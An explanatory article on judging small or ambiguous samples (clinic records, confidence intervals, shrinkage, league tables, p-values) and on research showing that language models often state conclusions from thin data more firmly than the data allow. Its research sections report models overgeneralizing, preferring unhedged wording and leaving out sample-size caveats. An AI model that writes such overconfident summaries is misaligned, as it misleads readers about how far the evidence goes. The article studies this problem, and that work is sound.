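# Overconfident summaries of thin or ambiguous data by language models

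## What small samples and ambiguous data can support

Many people use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarize tables, survey results and research papers. A summary is overconfident when it states a conclusion more firmly than the data allow. This can happen when the data are thin, meaning there are too few observations to settle the question, or ambiguous, meaning they fit more than one conclusion however many observations there are. People who test the models run into the problem too. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the usual error bars on test scores are far too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. To judge whether a summary claims too much, a reader has to know what the data could have supported, which is a matter of ordinary statistics.

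Three clinics might offer the same treatment, with successes in 5 of 5 cases at clinic A, 46 of 50 at clinic B and 450 of 500 at clinic C. Clinic A has the highest success rate in past cases, at 100% compared with 92% and 90%. Summarizing this as "A is best" is naive, because someone choosing a clinic cares about the next patient, and each clinic's record is only a sample of what it would achieve over a much longer run. The difference between the rate in the sample and the long-run rate is sampling error.

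A clinic with a true success rate of 90% has a 59% chance of five successes in a row (0.9⁵). At a true rate of 80% the chance is 33%, and at 60% it is still 8%. A's record therefore fits a clinic that is better than C, about the same as C, or a good deal worse.

### A range for each clinic

A confidence interval is a range computed from a sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For a success rate, most introductory textbooks give the interval as p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of cases. This formula fails for clinic A, which succeeded in all five of its cases. Because p is 1, the term under the root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though five cases can't show that the clinic never fails.

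The trouble is not confined to perfect scores. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the textbook interval really contains the true value. With a true rate of 50%, the supposed 95% interval succeeds 95.1% of the time for 17 observations and only 91.9% of the time for 40, so more data can make it worse. For samples of 40 or fewer they recommended two alternatives, one of which is the interval that Wilson introduced in 1927. The version in NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, comes to this:

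(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. For clinic A, the numerator is 1 + 0.384 ± 0.384 and the denominator is 1.768, so the interval runs from 57% to 100%. The same steps give 81% to 97% for B and 87% to 92% for C, whose whole interval lies inside A's.

The typical error of an average equals the spread of the individual observations divided by the square root of their number, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, traced this result to Abraham de Moivre in 1730 and called it dangerous because ignorance of it has caused harm. For clinics with a true rate near 90%, the typical error is about 13 percentage points with 5 cases, 4 points with 50 and 1.3 points with 500.

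A 95% interval describes how the method performs over many samples. It does not mean that A's true rate has a 95% probability of lying between 57 and 100%. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, lists that reading among the errors that persist even in people with advanced statistical training. Calculating a probability for the clinic's own rate also requires a prior, which is an assumption about how likely different rates were before seeing the data.

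### Shrinkage, and what it depends on

That ingredient is a prior, a statement of how plausible each success rate was before anyone saw the data. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. With this prior, the average of the plausible rates after seeing the data is (successes + 1)/(n + 2), as though each clinic had recorded one extra success and one extra failure. For an unbroken run of successes, this formula is Laplace's rule of succession. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces its history back to the eighteenth century.

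| Clinic | Record | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval | Estimate with uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 100% | 57 to 100% | 85.7% |
| B | 46 of 50 | 92% | 81 to 97% | 90.4% |
| C | 450 of 500 | 90% | 87 to 92% | 89.8% |

A drops from first place to last because of shrinkage, which moves an estimate towards a prior or group average. Estimates based on fewer observations move further, so A's shifts by 14 points and C's by a fifth of a point.

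Concluding that A is worst would also be a mistake. The uniform prior pulls estimates towards 50%, which seems harsh for a treatment that works nine times in ten elsewhere. A prior with the weight of ten imaginary cases, nine of them successes, pulls estimates towards 90% instead. They become 93.3% for A, 91.7% for B and 90.0% for C, so A ranks first again. This kind of prior is closer to normal practice. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, shrank their estimates for schools towards the group average, on the default assumption that institutions are broadly similar after suitable adjustments. Because A's rank depends on the choice of prior, its five cases don't establish whether it is best or worst.

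The prior also gives the probability that A is truly better than C. Under the uniform prior, after five successes in five cases, the chance that A's true rate lies below any value r is r to the sixth power. For r = 0.9 that is 53%, so the chance that A's rate exceeds 90% is 47%. Allowing for the uncertainty in C's own rate does not change the rounded figure. The clinic with the perfect record therefore has a slightly less than even chance of being better than the one with fifty failures. A different prior would give a different number, and with only five cases it could be very different.

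### Why small groups fill both ends of a ranking

If a hundred clinics each have a true success rate of 90% and five cases, about 59 will show a perfect record, about 33 will show 80%, and about eight will show 60% or less. A clinic with the same true rate and 500 cases will nearly always show between 87% and 93%. In a table ranking clinics of both sizes, the small ones will take the top and bottom places, even though all the clinics are equally good.

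Wainer and Harris Zwerling found this pattern in the fifth-grade test scores of 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Advocates of small schools had pointed out that small schools were unusually common among the high performers. Six of the 50 top-scoring schools were indeed among the 50 smallest, four times the number expected if size made no difference. But so were nine of the 50 lowest-scoring schools. Across all the schools, size and average score were essentially unrelated. In the eleventh grade, larger schools did better on average, which Wainer attributed to their wider choice of courses and specialist teachers.

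By then, funders had spent a lot of money on small schools because many of the top-performing schools were small. The Gates Foundation began backing small schools in the late 1990s and by 2001 had given about $1.7 billion to education projects. In 2005 it announced a move away from breaking up large high schools. This kind of pattern is easy to misread. Gelman (2005) wrote that most of his statistics students got a version of the puzzle about county cancer rates wrong every year.

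### Ranks are shakier than the values behind them

Rising (2021) points out in *Uncertainty in Ranking* that estimated values fully determine estimated ranks, so any uncertainty in the values carries over to the ranks. This matters more when many institutions have similar values, because a small change in one institution's value then moves it past many others.

In *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* (1998), Marshall and Spiegelhalter estimated how precisely 52 British fertility clinics could be ranked using data from 25,730 treatments in 1994–95. They started with each clinic's live birth rate, adjusted for its mix of patients. For each clinic they drew a plausible true rate at random from a bell curve around its adjusted rate, then ranked the 52 draws, and they repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of a clinic's simulated ranks gave an interval for its place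 in the table.

The clinics did differ, since 18 of them had rates whose intervals excluded the national average. Even so, Marshall and Spiegelhalter could confidently place only one clinic in the bottom quarter and five in the top quarter. Southmead General Hospital ranked sixth from the top with a rate of 21.5%, but it had only 82 treatments, and they could not even be sure that it belonged in the top half. Clinics in the middle were hard to rank even when they were large. Bourne Hall's rate of 14.1% was fairly precise because it had 1,315 treatments, yet its true rank could have been anywhere from 15th to 36th from the bottom. A clinic in Sheffield fell 22 places in a year because of a change in its birth rate that was within the range of chance.

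The clinic table still held some information, since the clinics' ranks in the two years had a correlation of 0.65. Ranks at the ends of a list can also be precise. In the maths results of PISA, the international school test, *csranks* (2024) puts the United Kingdom's true rank anywhere between 7th and 23rd, while the ranges for Mexico and Chile contain only two places each.

### When more data would not help

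Clinic A's record is thin, and waiting for more patients would fix that, though slowly. Ambiguous data, such as school results, need a different remedy. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter used the A-level results (English school-leaving exams, usually taken at 18) of 21,654 students to compare the raw averages of 325 schools and colleges with estimates adjusted for the students' results at 16. The correlation was only 0.59. Some institutions had low raw averages and high adjusted ones, and others the reverse.

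If a school's students leave with poor grades but do better than similar students elsewhere, the school could be judged good or bad depending on which measure is used. Doubling the number of students would make both measures more precise but wouldn't resolve the disagreement between them. That would take a decision about which question matters, or a different kind of information. For example, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter noted that adjusting exam results at 16 for attainment at 11 was not enough, because the junior school a student had attended also explained a considerable part of the differences. Real data are often both thin and ambiguous. Even after adjustment for earlier attainment, about two-thirds of the possible pairs of institutions in a sample of 75 were too close to tell apart.

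A large sample can also be wrong because of bias, an error that pushes results in one direction. Adding cases reduces sampling error but not bias, and an interval does not show it. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter cite reports that Californian hospitals tended to discharge patients early so that deaths soon afterwards would not count against them. Ten thousand such records would give a very narrow interval around a death rate that is too low. Clinic C's 500 cases deserve the same suspicion until someone has checked which patients it accepts and how it defines a success.

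A large sample can still include few cases relevant to a particular question. Suppose six of C's 500 patients had a rare complication and five of those six did well. For a patient with that complication, the relevant interval is 44 to 97%, even wider than A's. School comparisons have the same problem. In one English education authority, the number of A-level students per school ranged from 8 to 81 a year, and a comparison of, say, physics departments would use only a fraction of those students.

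### What a p-value adds

Reports on data often rely on p-values as well. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance, informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result equal to or more extreme than the one observed. By convention, researchers call a result "significant" when p is below 0.05. If clinic A's true rate were 90%, the same as C's observed rate, the chance of five successes in five would be 0.59, so A's result is not significantly different from 90%. This doesn't show that A and C are equally good. A true rate of 60% gives a p-value of 0.08, so it isn't rejected either, and A can't have both rates. Five cases could not have shown that A's true rate is above 90%, because even a perfect score would not be significant; A would need 29 successes in a row. *Absence of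 evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) warned doctors against treating a non-significant result from a small study as evidence of no difference, because it may mean only that the study was small.

A statistically significant result is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Wasserstein and Lazar call a p-value near 0.05, taken by itself, only weak evidence against the hypothesis being tested. Small studies add another problem. When the true effect is small and the data are noisy, only an exaggerated estimate can reach significance, as Gelman explains in *He's a history teacher and he has a statistics question*. One commenter simulated this with two groups of four observations and a true difference of 0.1. In the runs that reached significance, the apparent difference was typically ten to twenty times too large.

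One sentence can report the three clinics' results fairly, without a p-value: "Clinic C succeeded in 90% of 500 cases (95% interval 87 to 92%) and clinic B in 92% of 50 (81 to 97%), so the data don't show which is better, and clinic A succeeded in all five of its cases, which are too few to show whether it is better or worse than either."

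## What counts as overconfidence in a report on data

A report on data is overconfident when it sounds more certain than the data justify. For example, "Clinic A is best" can be overconfident when a sentence that gives an interval for each clinic, based on the same records, is not. Comparing a report's wording with its data is more useful here than the standard in much research on overconfident language models, which compares how sure a model sounds with how often its answers are right.

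Evidential support is how strongly the data back a claim, regardless of who makes it or how they word it. Expressed certainty is how sure the wording sounds to a reader. Internal confidence is the model's own estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. Researchers estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to different answers, how often it repeats an answer when asked several times, or activity inside the network.

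Suppose seven people try a sleep app and six report sleeping better. The confident summary "The app improves sleep" is weakly supported by this data. The 95% interval for the share of users who would report better sleep runs from 49% to 97%, and without a comparison group, nobody knows how many of the seven would have slept better anyway.

A model's internal confidence can also differ from evidential support. For example, a table might list 20 heart patients, ten of them on statins, with one heart attack in the statin group and two in the other. A model trained on the medical literature may treat "statins reduce heart attacks" as nearly certain, and large trials justify that confidence, but the table hardly supports the claim. A model may also have low confidence in a result that a table with 50,000 rows strongly supports, because the result clashes with what the model learned in training.

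### What gets lost between the model and the reader

The certainty a model expresses can also differ from its internal confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this difference. They put multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 and trivia questions to GPT-4o, and used each model's probabilities to calculate its confidence in its own answers. Then 122 people, who did not see those probabilities, read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

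Steyvers and colleagues compared the models' internal confidence with the readers' estimates using AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers' estimates scored about 0.6. The models' probabilities contained a fair amount of information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the readers.

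Another 179 people read explanations of three lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They were more confident in the answers when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, but these did not become more accurate.

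Asking a model to state its confidence as a number does not necessarily prevent overconfidence. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) found that GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, before any extra training, gave confidence scores bunched around values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95.

A report on data is overconfident when it expresses more certainty than the evidence supports, whatever the model's internal confidence. If a model is internally certain that the sleep app works and writes that it does, its wording matches its internal state but still misleads the reader about what data from seven users can establish. Internal confidence matters more when fixing the problem, because a model that represents the doubt internally but leaves it out of the report needs different treatment from one that never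 represents it.

### Related faults

Overconfidence differs from hallucination, in which a model makes something up, such as a court case that never happened or a figure that appears nowhere in the table. "The app improves sleep" contains no invented fact of that kind, and every number in an overconfident report could match the source. A model can also hedge a figure it has invented, using words such as "may" that weaken the claim.

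Overconfidence in a report on data also differs from poor calibration on factual questions. A question about the capital of Kiribati has a settled answer, so any doubt is about the model's memory, and looking the answer up removes it. Researchers measure calibration over many such questions by checking, for example, whether about 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence are right. When a model reports on a table, it already has the figures, and even a perfect reading of them would leave doubt about the long-run rates. An experimenter can measure calibration here by simulating samples from known rates. The true rates are seldom known for real datasets, so the usual standard has to be how strong a claim the data can support.

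Overgeneralization concerns scope, meaning whom or what a claim covers. A survey of 20,000 Dutch students may support a precise claim about Dutch students, but a report that applies it to "young people" overgeneralizes despite the large sample. "The new schedule worked better than the old one at this clinic" is narrow in scope but probably overconfident if it rests on nine patients. In 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee reported a strong bias towards overgeneralization in many widely used models. They counted lost quantities ("23% of participants" becoming "people"), past-tense findings rewritten in the present tense, and descriptions turned into recommendations as overgeneralizations, even if the broader claim was true.

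The two faults often occur together, as in "The app improves sleep," which extends the result to everyone and omits the uncertainty.

### Keeping the rates fixed

One simple test for overconfidence is to change the number of observations in a dataset while keeping the observed rates fixed, and see whether the wording of the conclusion changes. For example, the rates could come from a shop that tries two versions of a sign-up page, where 60% of visitors sign up on version A and 40% on version B.

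| Visitors per version | Sign-ups on A and B | Chance of a gap at least this wide if both true rates are 50% | A conclusion that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 and 4 | 50% | "There were too few visitors to tell which is better." |
| 100 | 60 and 40 | 0.6% | "A very probably does better, by 6 to 33 percentage points." |
| 1,000 | 600 and 400 | practically zero | "A does better, by 16 to 24 percentage points." |

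A model that gives the same answer for all three samples has failed, whether it says "Version A performs better" or "Version A may perform better", because nobody could tell from the sentence whether it rests on 20 visitors or 2,000. The second answer is acceptable for the smallest sample.

Each table in the test needs several runs because models vary their wording from one run to the next. The tester should also remove the figures from the conclusions before comparing them, since otherwise a model could pass by copying "10 visitors" into an unchanged verdict. People who have not seen the tables can then sort the conclusions by how sure they sound. AUC can be used as a score here too, and it would be 0.5 if the wording gave no clue to the sample size.

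A model can pass this test and still be overconfident. Its wording might go from "A is better" to "A is clearly better" to "A is beyond doubt better" as the sample grows, but even the first is too strong for ten visitors per version. The test also misses problems that more observations would not solve. Data can be ambiguous, for example, when school results favour different schools on different measures. A tester can then keep the sample size the same and add a column that favours a different school, which should weaken the model's wording. In the shop example, a note that version A was shown mainly to returning customers should also weaken it.

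### Hard cases

A claim can be true even if the study being reported doesn't support it. "These data show that statins prevent heart attacks" is overconfident as a report on the 20 patients, because it presents their data as the basis for the claim. "Larger trials show that statins prevent heart attacks, and this table is too small to add much" is fine. The distinction came up in *Generics in science communication*, where Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to rate research claims. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its high ratings by citing established knowledge or a scientific consensus. Peters and colleagues accept that this can be reasonable, but they warn that published studies under-report null results, which a model may not allow for. Citing a weak study can also do harm, because research reviewed in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) suggests that people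 may trust a claim more when it has a citation, even if the support is weak.

A claim can be overconfident even when the report states the sample size. "The app improves sleep (n = 7)" may be enough in a statistics journal, where readers will adjust for the small sample, but it is overconfident in a summary for managers, who may not know whether seven is a lot. Even a range may be hard to interpret. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave people a UK unemployment figure with its official margin of error, a margin half as wide or one twice as wide. The width made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with. A sample size alone gives these readers even less information than a range.

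A faithful summary of a paper that overclaims is harder to judge. If the paper says that the app improves sleep and the summary repeats this, the model has added no certainty. The paper supports the sentence "The paper concludes that the app improves sleep" but not "The app improves sleep", which misinforms readers. Whether to blame the model depends on the task. A model translating the paper should keep the overclaim, but a model asked whether the app works should mention the seven users. Such papers are fairly common, since earlier analyses that Peters and colleagues cite found many scientists making broad claims from small, unrepresentative samples.

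The last case is a report that attaches "may" to every claim. The wording suits its weak claims but understates its strong ones, and readers can't tell which is which. Such a report can still be well calibrated. If 70% of its claims are true and it labels each one "70% likely", it is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. A participant in the study by Peters and colleagues complained that a conclusion with "might" in it "doesn't need any study at all to say that".

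Readers may also learn to ignore common hedges. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted GPT-4o to include expressions of certainty in its answers to questions. In Japanese, where speakers hedge a lot, 59% of these expressions were weak, such as "I think". In English, 96% were moderate or strong. The researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three language pairs and asked whether they would rely on an answer or look it up. The Japanese–English speakers were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues argue that readers give less weight to common hedges. Their results fit this explanation, but the two languages also differ in other ways.

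### The objection that summaries are supposed to leave things out

Some people think that critics of language models forget that a summary has to drop detail. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch makes this case against Peters and Chin-Yee, who in much of their study compared summaries with the abstracts of papers, mostly from leading medical journals, and counted any broader wording as an error. Abstracts are unusually cautious. In the discussion sections of the same papers, scientists routinely go further, linking their results to other work and suggesting what they might mean. Grawitch places summaries between abstracts and discussion sections, because readers expect some interpretation and don't need every caveat. On this view, Peters and Chin-Yee measured how closely models stick to a text, and their results are much weaker evidence about whether models distort the science.

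This is a reasonable objection to treating every change of tense as a mistake. It is weaker when the summary leaves out the fact that the data can't settle the question. "Too few visitors to tell" is as short as most verdicts, so a summary can express suitable doubt without including any statistics. A summary's purpose also includes how readers will use it. Experiments suggest that they take a plain statement as a confident claim rather than a rough first impression, so leaving out the doubt can mislead them.

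Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave 25 people difficult questions about capital cities. The participants saw only the opening words of an AI agent's answer, and chose between relying on it and looking the answer up later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time, whether it began with a confident phrase such as "I'm certain it's" or a plain one such as "The answer is". When it began with a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

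In a longer version of the game, players received feedback and earned points by relying on the agent only when it was right. For one group, the agent gave five wrong answers in confident wording during the first 20 of 50 rounds. These players scored lower than a group with a well-calibrated agent, even in the later rounds, when the agent's wording had become a reliable guide to whether it was right. Each group had only 25 people, and questions about capital cities are very different from reports on data. Even so, Zhou and colleagues give good reason to doubt that readers supply missing caveats themselves.

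Peters and colleagues tested sentences much closer to those in a research summary. They wrote each of 18 conclusions from psychology and medical journals in three ways. The first was a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no "some" or "many", such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". The second used the past tense, and the third had a hedge, either "might" or "the study suggests". They collected ratings from 192 laypeople, 240 people with postgraduate degrees, and 50 runs each of ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both current in 2025. The ratings, on five-point scales, covered how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was and how much impact it would have.

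Across all the groups, generics were rated as applying more widely than past-tense claims (by 0.36 points) and hedged ones (by 0.30). Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did for how widely they applied, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 0.53 points higher. Both models also rated the generics as more credible than laypeople did, by 1.05 and 0.69 points respectively. A psychologist could therefore write a generic with several unstated limits in mind, and a lay reader would miss some of them.

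The participants also chose which wording best fit a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. Of the people who made a choice, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% preferred "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 picked "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 52% of its runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 was closer to the participants, choosing the "suggests" wording in 56% of runs and the "is" wording in 4%.

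The ratings have some limits as evidence about overconfidence. Participants saw each sentence without the rest of the paper, and some may have rated how broad it sounded without believing the finding applied that widely. Peters and colleagues also did not measure what participants already knew about each topic.

In a summary of thin data, changing "works better" to "worked better" may not stop readers from taking the claim too broadly. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, note that people need very little evidence to accept a generic as true. They compared health headlines and found that readers took generics to apply slightly more widely than headlines with "some", but no more widely than headlines in the past tense.

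### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Writers might leave out uncertainty for fear that readers will stop trusting the report. Van der Bles and colleagues tested how uncertainty affects trust in four experiments with a total of 4,249 people. In one, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The key number appeared alone, with a range, or with a statement that the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number was 4.52 when it appeared alone and 4.31 with the range, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the verbal statement, it was 3.51.

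Across all four experiments, ranges reduced trust in the numbers slightly (by 0.15 standard deviations) and verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it more (by 0.55). Ranges hardly changed trust in the people behind the numbers. Adding "an estimated" to a figure did not make people think it was any less certain. The researchers also tried a range in a live BBC News article about unemployment. The 1,531 readers who answered their questions noticed the uncertainty when the article gave a range, but did not trust the figure or the statisticians any less.

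*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source. Older results were more mixed. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which 25 to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

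All of these studies used statistics from official or scientific sources, and most of the statistics were fairly precise. When data are thin, the writer may be right to want readers to trust the number less. Van der Bles and colleagues similarly say that it is reasonable to trust a figure less after learning how uncertain it is. It is more useful in practice to know whether hedges help people avoid errors.

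*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how hedges in AI answers affect the people who read them. In the study, 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them could see answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. For one group, a random half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". This group agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time and got 72.8% of the questions right. People who saw the answers without hedges agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% right. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

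The benefit came from the questions the AI got wrong. On those, people who saw no hedges were right 33.0% of the time, and people who saw first-person hedges 47.8%. People with no AI did better than either group, at 64.7%. The hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future. Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so the hedges appeared on right answers as often as on wrong ones. They still helped, apparently by making people more careful. Hedges placed mainly on doubtful answers might help more.

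Marking uncertainty in more detail is not always better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw uncertainty marked at different levels of detail in an AI's answers. Marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more often, with no sign that they became better at spotting errors. Marks on the relations stated in an answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. The researchers suspect that some people relied on the marks instead of checking for themselves, which would be risky when the marks are wrong.

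## Whether models take sample size into account

A model can answer exam questions about sampling error correctly and still write "Clinic A is best" based on five cases. Most research has tested whether models can solve puzzles whose answer depends on sample size. Few researchers have checked whether a model mentions sample size without being asked, although that matters more to someone reading a summary.

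### The hospital problem

The best-known puzzle comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). A town has two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. Roughly half of all babies are boys, but the share varies from day to day. Over a year, which hospital has more days when over 60% of the babies born are boys?

The smaller hospital has more days on which over 60% of the babies born are boys. With 15 births a day, that means at least 10 boys, which happens on about 15% of days, or roughly 55 days a year. With 45 births a day at the larger hospital, it means at least 28 boys, which happens on about 7% of days, or roughly 25 days a year. Of the 95 students who answered, 21 chose the smaller hospital, 21 chose the larger one, and 53 expected the two to be about the same.

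In the hospital problem, the rate is known and the question is what samples it will produce. Someone summarizing data has to reason in the other direction, from a sample to an unknown rate, as in another of Tversky and Kahneman's puzzles. An urn contains red and white balls, two-thirds of one colour and one-third of the other. One person draws 5 balls and gets 4 red and 1 white, while another draws 20 and gets 12 red and 8 white. The second sample is better evidence that the urn is mostly red. Each red ball doubles the odds of that and each white ball halves them, so the first sample gives odds of 8 to 1 (2³) and the second 16 to 1 (2⁴). Most people think the first sample is much better evidence, because 80% is more than 60%. People also tend to give odds well below the correct ones in problems like this. Neglecting sample size can therefore make them underconfident about large samples as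 well as overconfident about small ones.

People often neglect sample size, even when they have statistical training. Tversky and Kahneman described experienced research psychologists who put too much faith in small samples, a habit they called belief in the "law of small numbers". *Size matters*, a more recent article from the business school at UNSW in Australia, describes six experiments with 3,914 people. Siran Zhan and Krishna Savani varied the sample size behind a result by factors of 50, 100 and 400, and participants gave the differences minimal attention. With a sample of three, their average confidence was 6.6 out of 10. Statistics students and senior executives did no better than the public.

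### Models on the same puzzles

Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave the hospital problem to three chatbots. GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard picked the larger hospital, arguing that it had a larger sample to draw from. Most of the students had made a different mistake, expecting no difference between the hospitals. GPT-4 picked the smaller hospital. Talboy and Fuller told the models to answer "without qualifiers or disclaimers", so the test could not show whether they would otherwise have hedged. The test also used only one wording of one puzzle.

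Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, though on models released between 2022 and 2024. They asked twelve models 16 questions from psychology, repeating each question 100 times per model. Ten of the questions were about beliefs, such as estimates of probability. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight, and Llama 3 70B to five. These four models were about 41 percentage points more likely to answer a belief question rationally than older models from the same companies.

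Three of the ten questions were about sample size. One was the hospital problem. In another, young men register for the draft at two post offices, 25 a day at one and 100 at the other. The national average height is five feet nine, and the task is to say which office would record more days with an average of six feet or more. The third involved two urns with the same mix of red and green beads, one holding 10 beads and the other 100. A player draws 9 times from the smaller urn or 15 times from the larger one, putting the bead back each time, and has to guess the majority colour.

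| Share of rational answers | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Heights | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Urns | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 chose the small urn every time. The player puts each bead back, so only the number of draws matters, even though nine draws from ten beads may sound like nearly the whole urn. If 60% of the beads are red, the more common colour in the sample matches the more common colour in the urn 73% of the time after 9 draws and 79% after 15. A model that reliably applied the rule behind the hospital problem would have got this right. GPT-4 may instead have learned the answer to the hospital problem from its training text, since the puzzle has been in print since 1974.

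Llama's failure on the heights question is harder to interpret. If men's heights have a standard deviation of about three inches, the average of 25 men has a standard error of 0.6 inches, so six feet is five standard errors above the national average. The chance that a day's average exceeds six feet is below one in a million even at the smaller office. The smaller office is still more likely to have such a day, but both clerks would almost certainly record none, so the option that there is "no reason to expect" a difference is a defensible answer.

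Bini and colleagues found that adding a sentence telling the models to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers to belief questions by only 3.3 percentage points across the twelve models. The gain was significant only at the 10% level. It is also an average over all ten questions, so the effect on the three about sample size could have been larger or zero. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy on judgement questions by 4.4% in GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Those questions covered errors such as anchoring on an irrelevant number, but not sample size.

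Bini and colleagues also tested whether models mistake noise for a pattern. They showed six of the models a chart of 40 values, each a fixed share of the previous value plus a random shock, and asked for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash forecast as though more of each value carried over than did. The larger models were close to correct one step ahead but made the same error five steps ahead. Giving them more detail about the process behind the series made their one-step forecasts worse.

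### Reports written from finished statistics

Sample size is usually the only thing that matters in a puzzle, but in a real report it is one figure among many, and the writer has to decide whether to discuss it. Komarla (2026) tested a model on this kind of task in *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* Komarla founded Redo.io, a non-profit that helps people use California's Racial Justice Act, a 2020 law that lets defendants challenge convictions and sentences with statistical evidence of racial bias. On the organization's platform, which holds about 95,000 prison records, a lawyer chooses a group of similar cases, ordinary software does the calculations, and GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, writes the report.

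The software compares two ethnic groups in three ways. Relative risk is the probability of a given sentence in one group divided by the probability in the other, the odds ratio does the same with odds, and a chi-square test checks whether sentence and ethnicity are associated. GPT-5-mini received the results with their 95% intervals, p-values, group sizes and the count in each table cell, and it also received research papers on the law. It was told to combine the findings, flag limitations in the data and attribute any disparity to the system rather than to inherent criminal behaviour.

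Komarla generated 30 reports, varying the county, sentence, ethnic groups and controls for prior record. People with at least upper-level undergraduate training in statistics scored them from 0 to 1 on each part of a rubric, as did an LLM judge (a language model that scores a model's output). The judge was again GPT-5-mini, and it scored every report 15 times.

For intervals, a report had to discuss the width and whether the interval included 1, the value for no disparity. For p-values, it had to make clear whether the result passed the 0.05 threshold. For sample size, it had to give the number of cases, say whether there were enough, and consider how representative and evenly balanced the groups were, with a 60–40 split as the guideline.

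| What the report had to explain | LLM judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size, for the odds ratio and relative risk | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Sample size, for the chi-square test | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Differences between the three methods | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Limits of the prison records | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Interval for the relative risk | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Interval for the odds ratio | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| P-value | 0.89 | 0.84 |
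| Disparities as a product of the system | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Both the people and the LLM judge rated the reports lowest on sample size. The reports often gave the number of people in each group without explaining how small groups affect the reliability of the estimates. One example report defines the "balance ratio" in its glossary but, as printed in the paper, gives neither the ratio nor the number of people compared. The omission probably did little harm here, since the disparity had a p-value of 0.0005.

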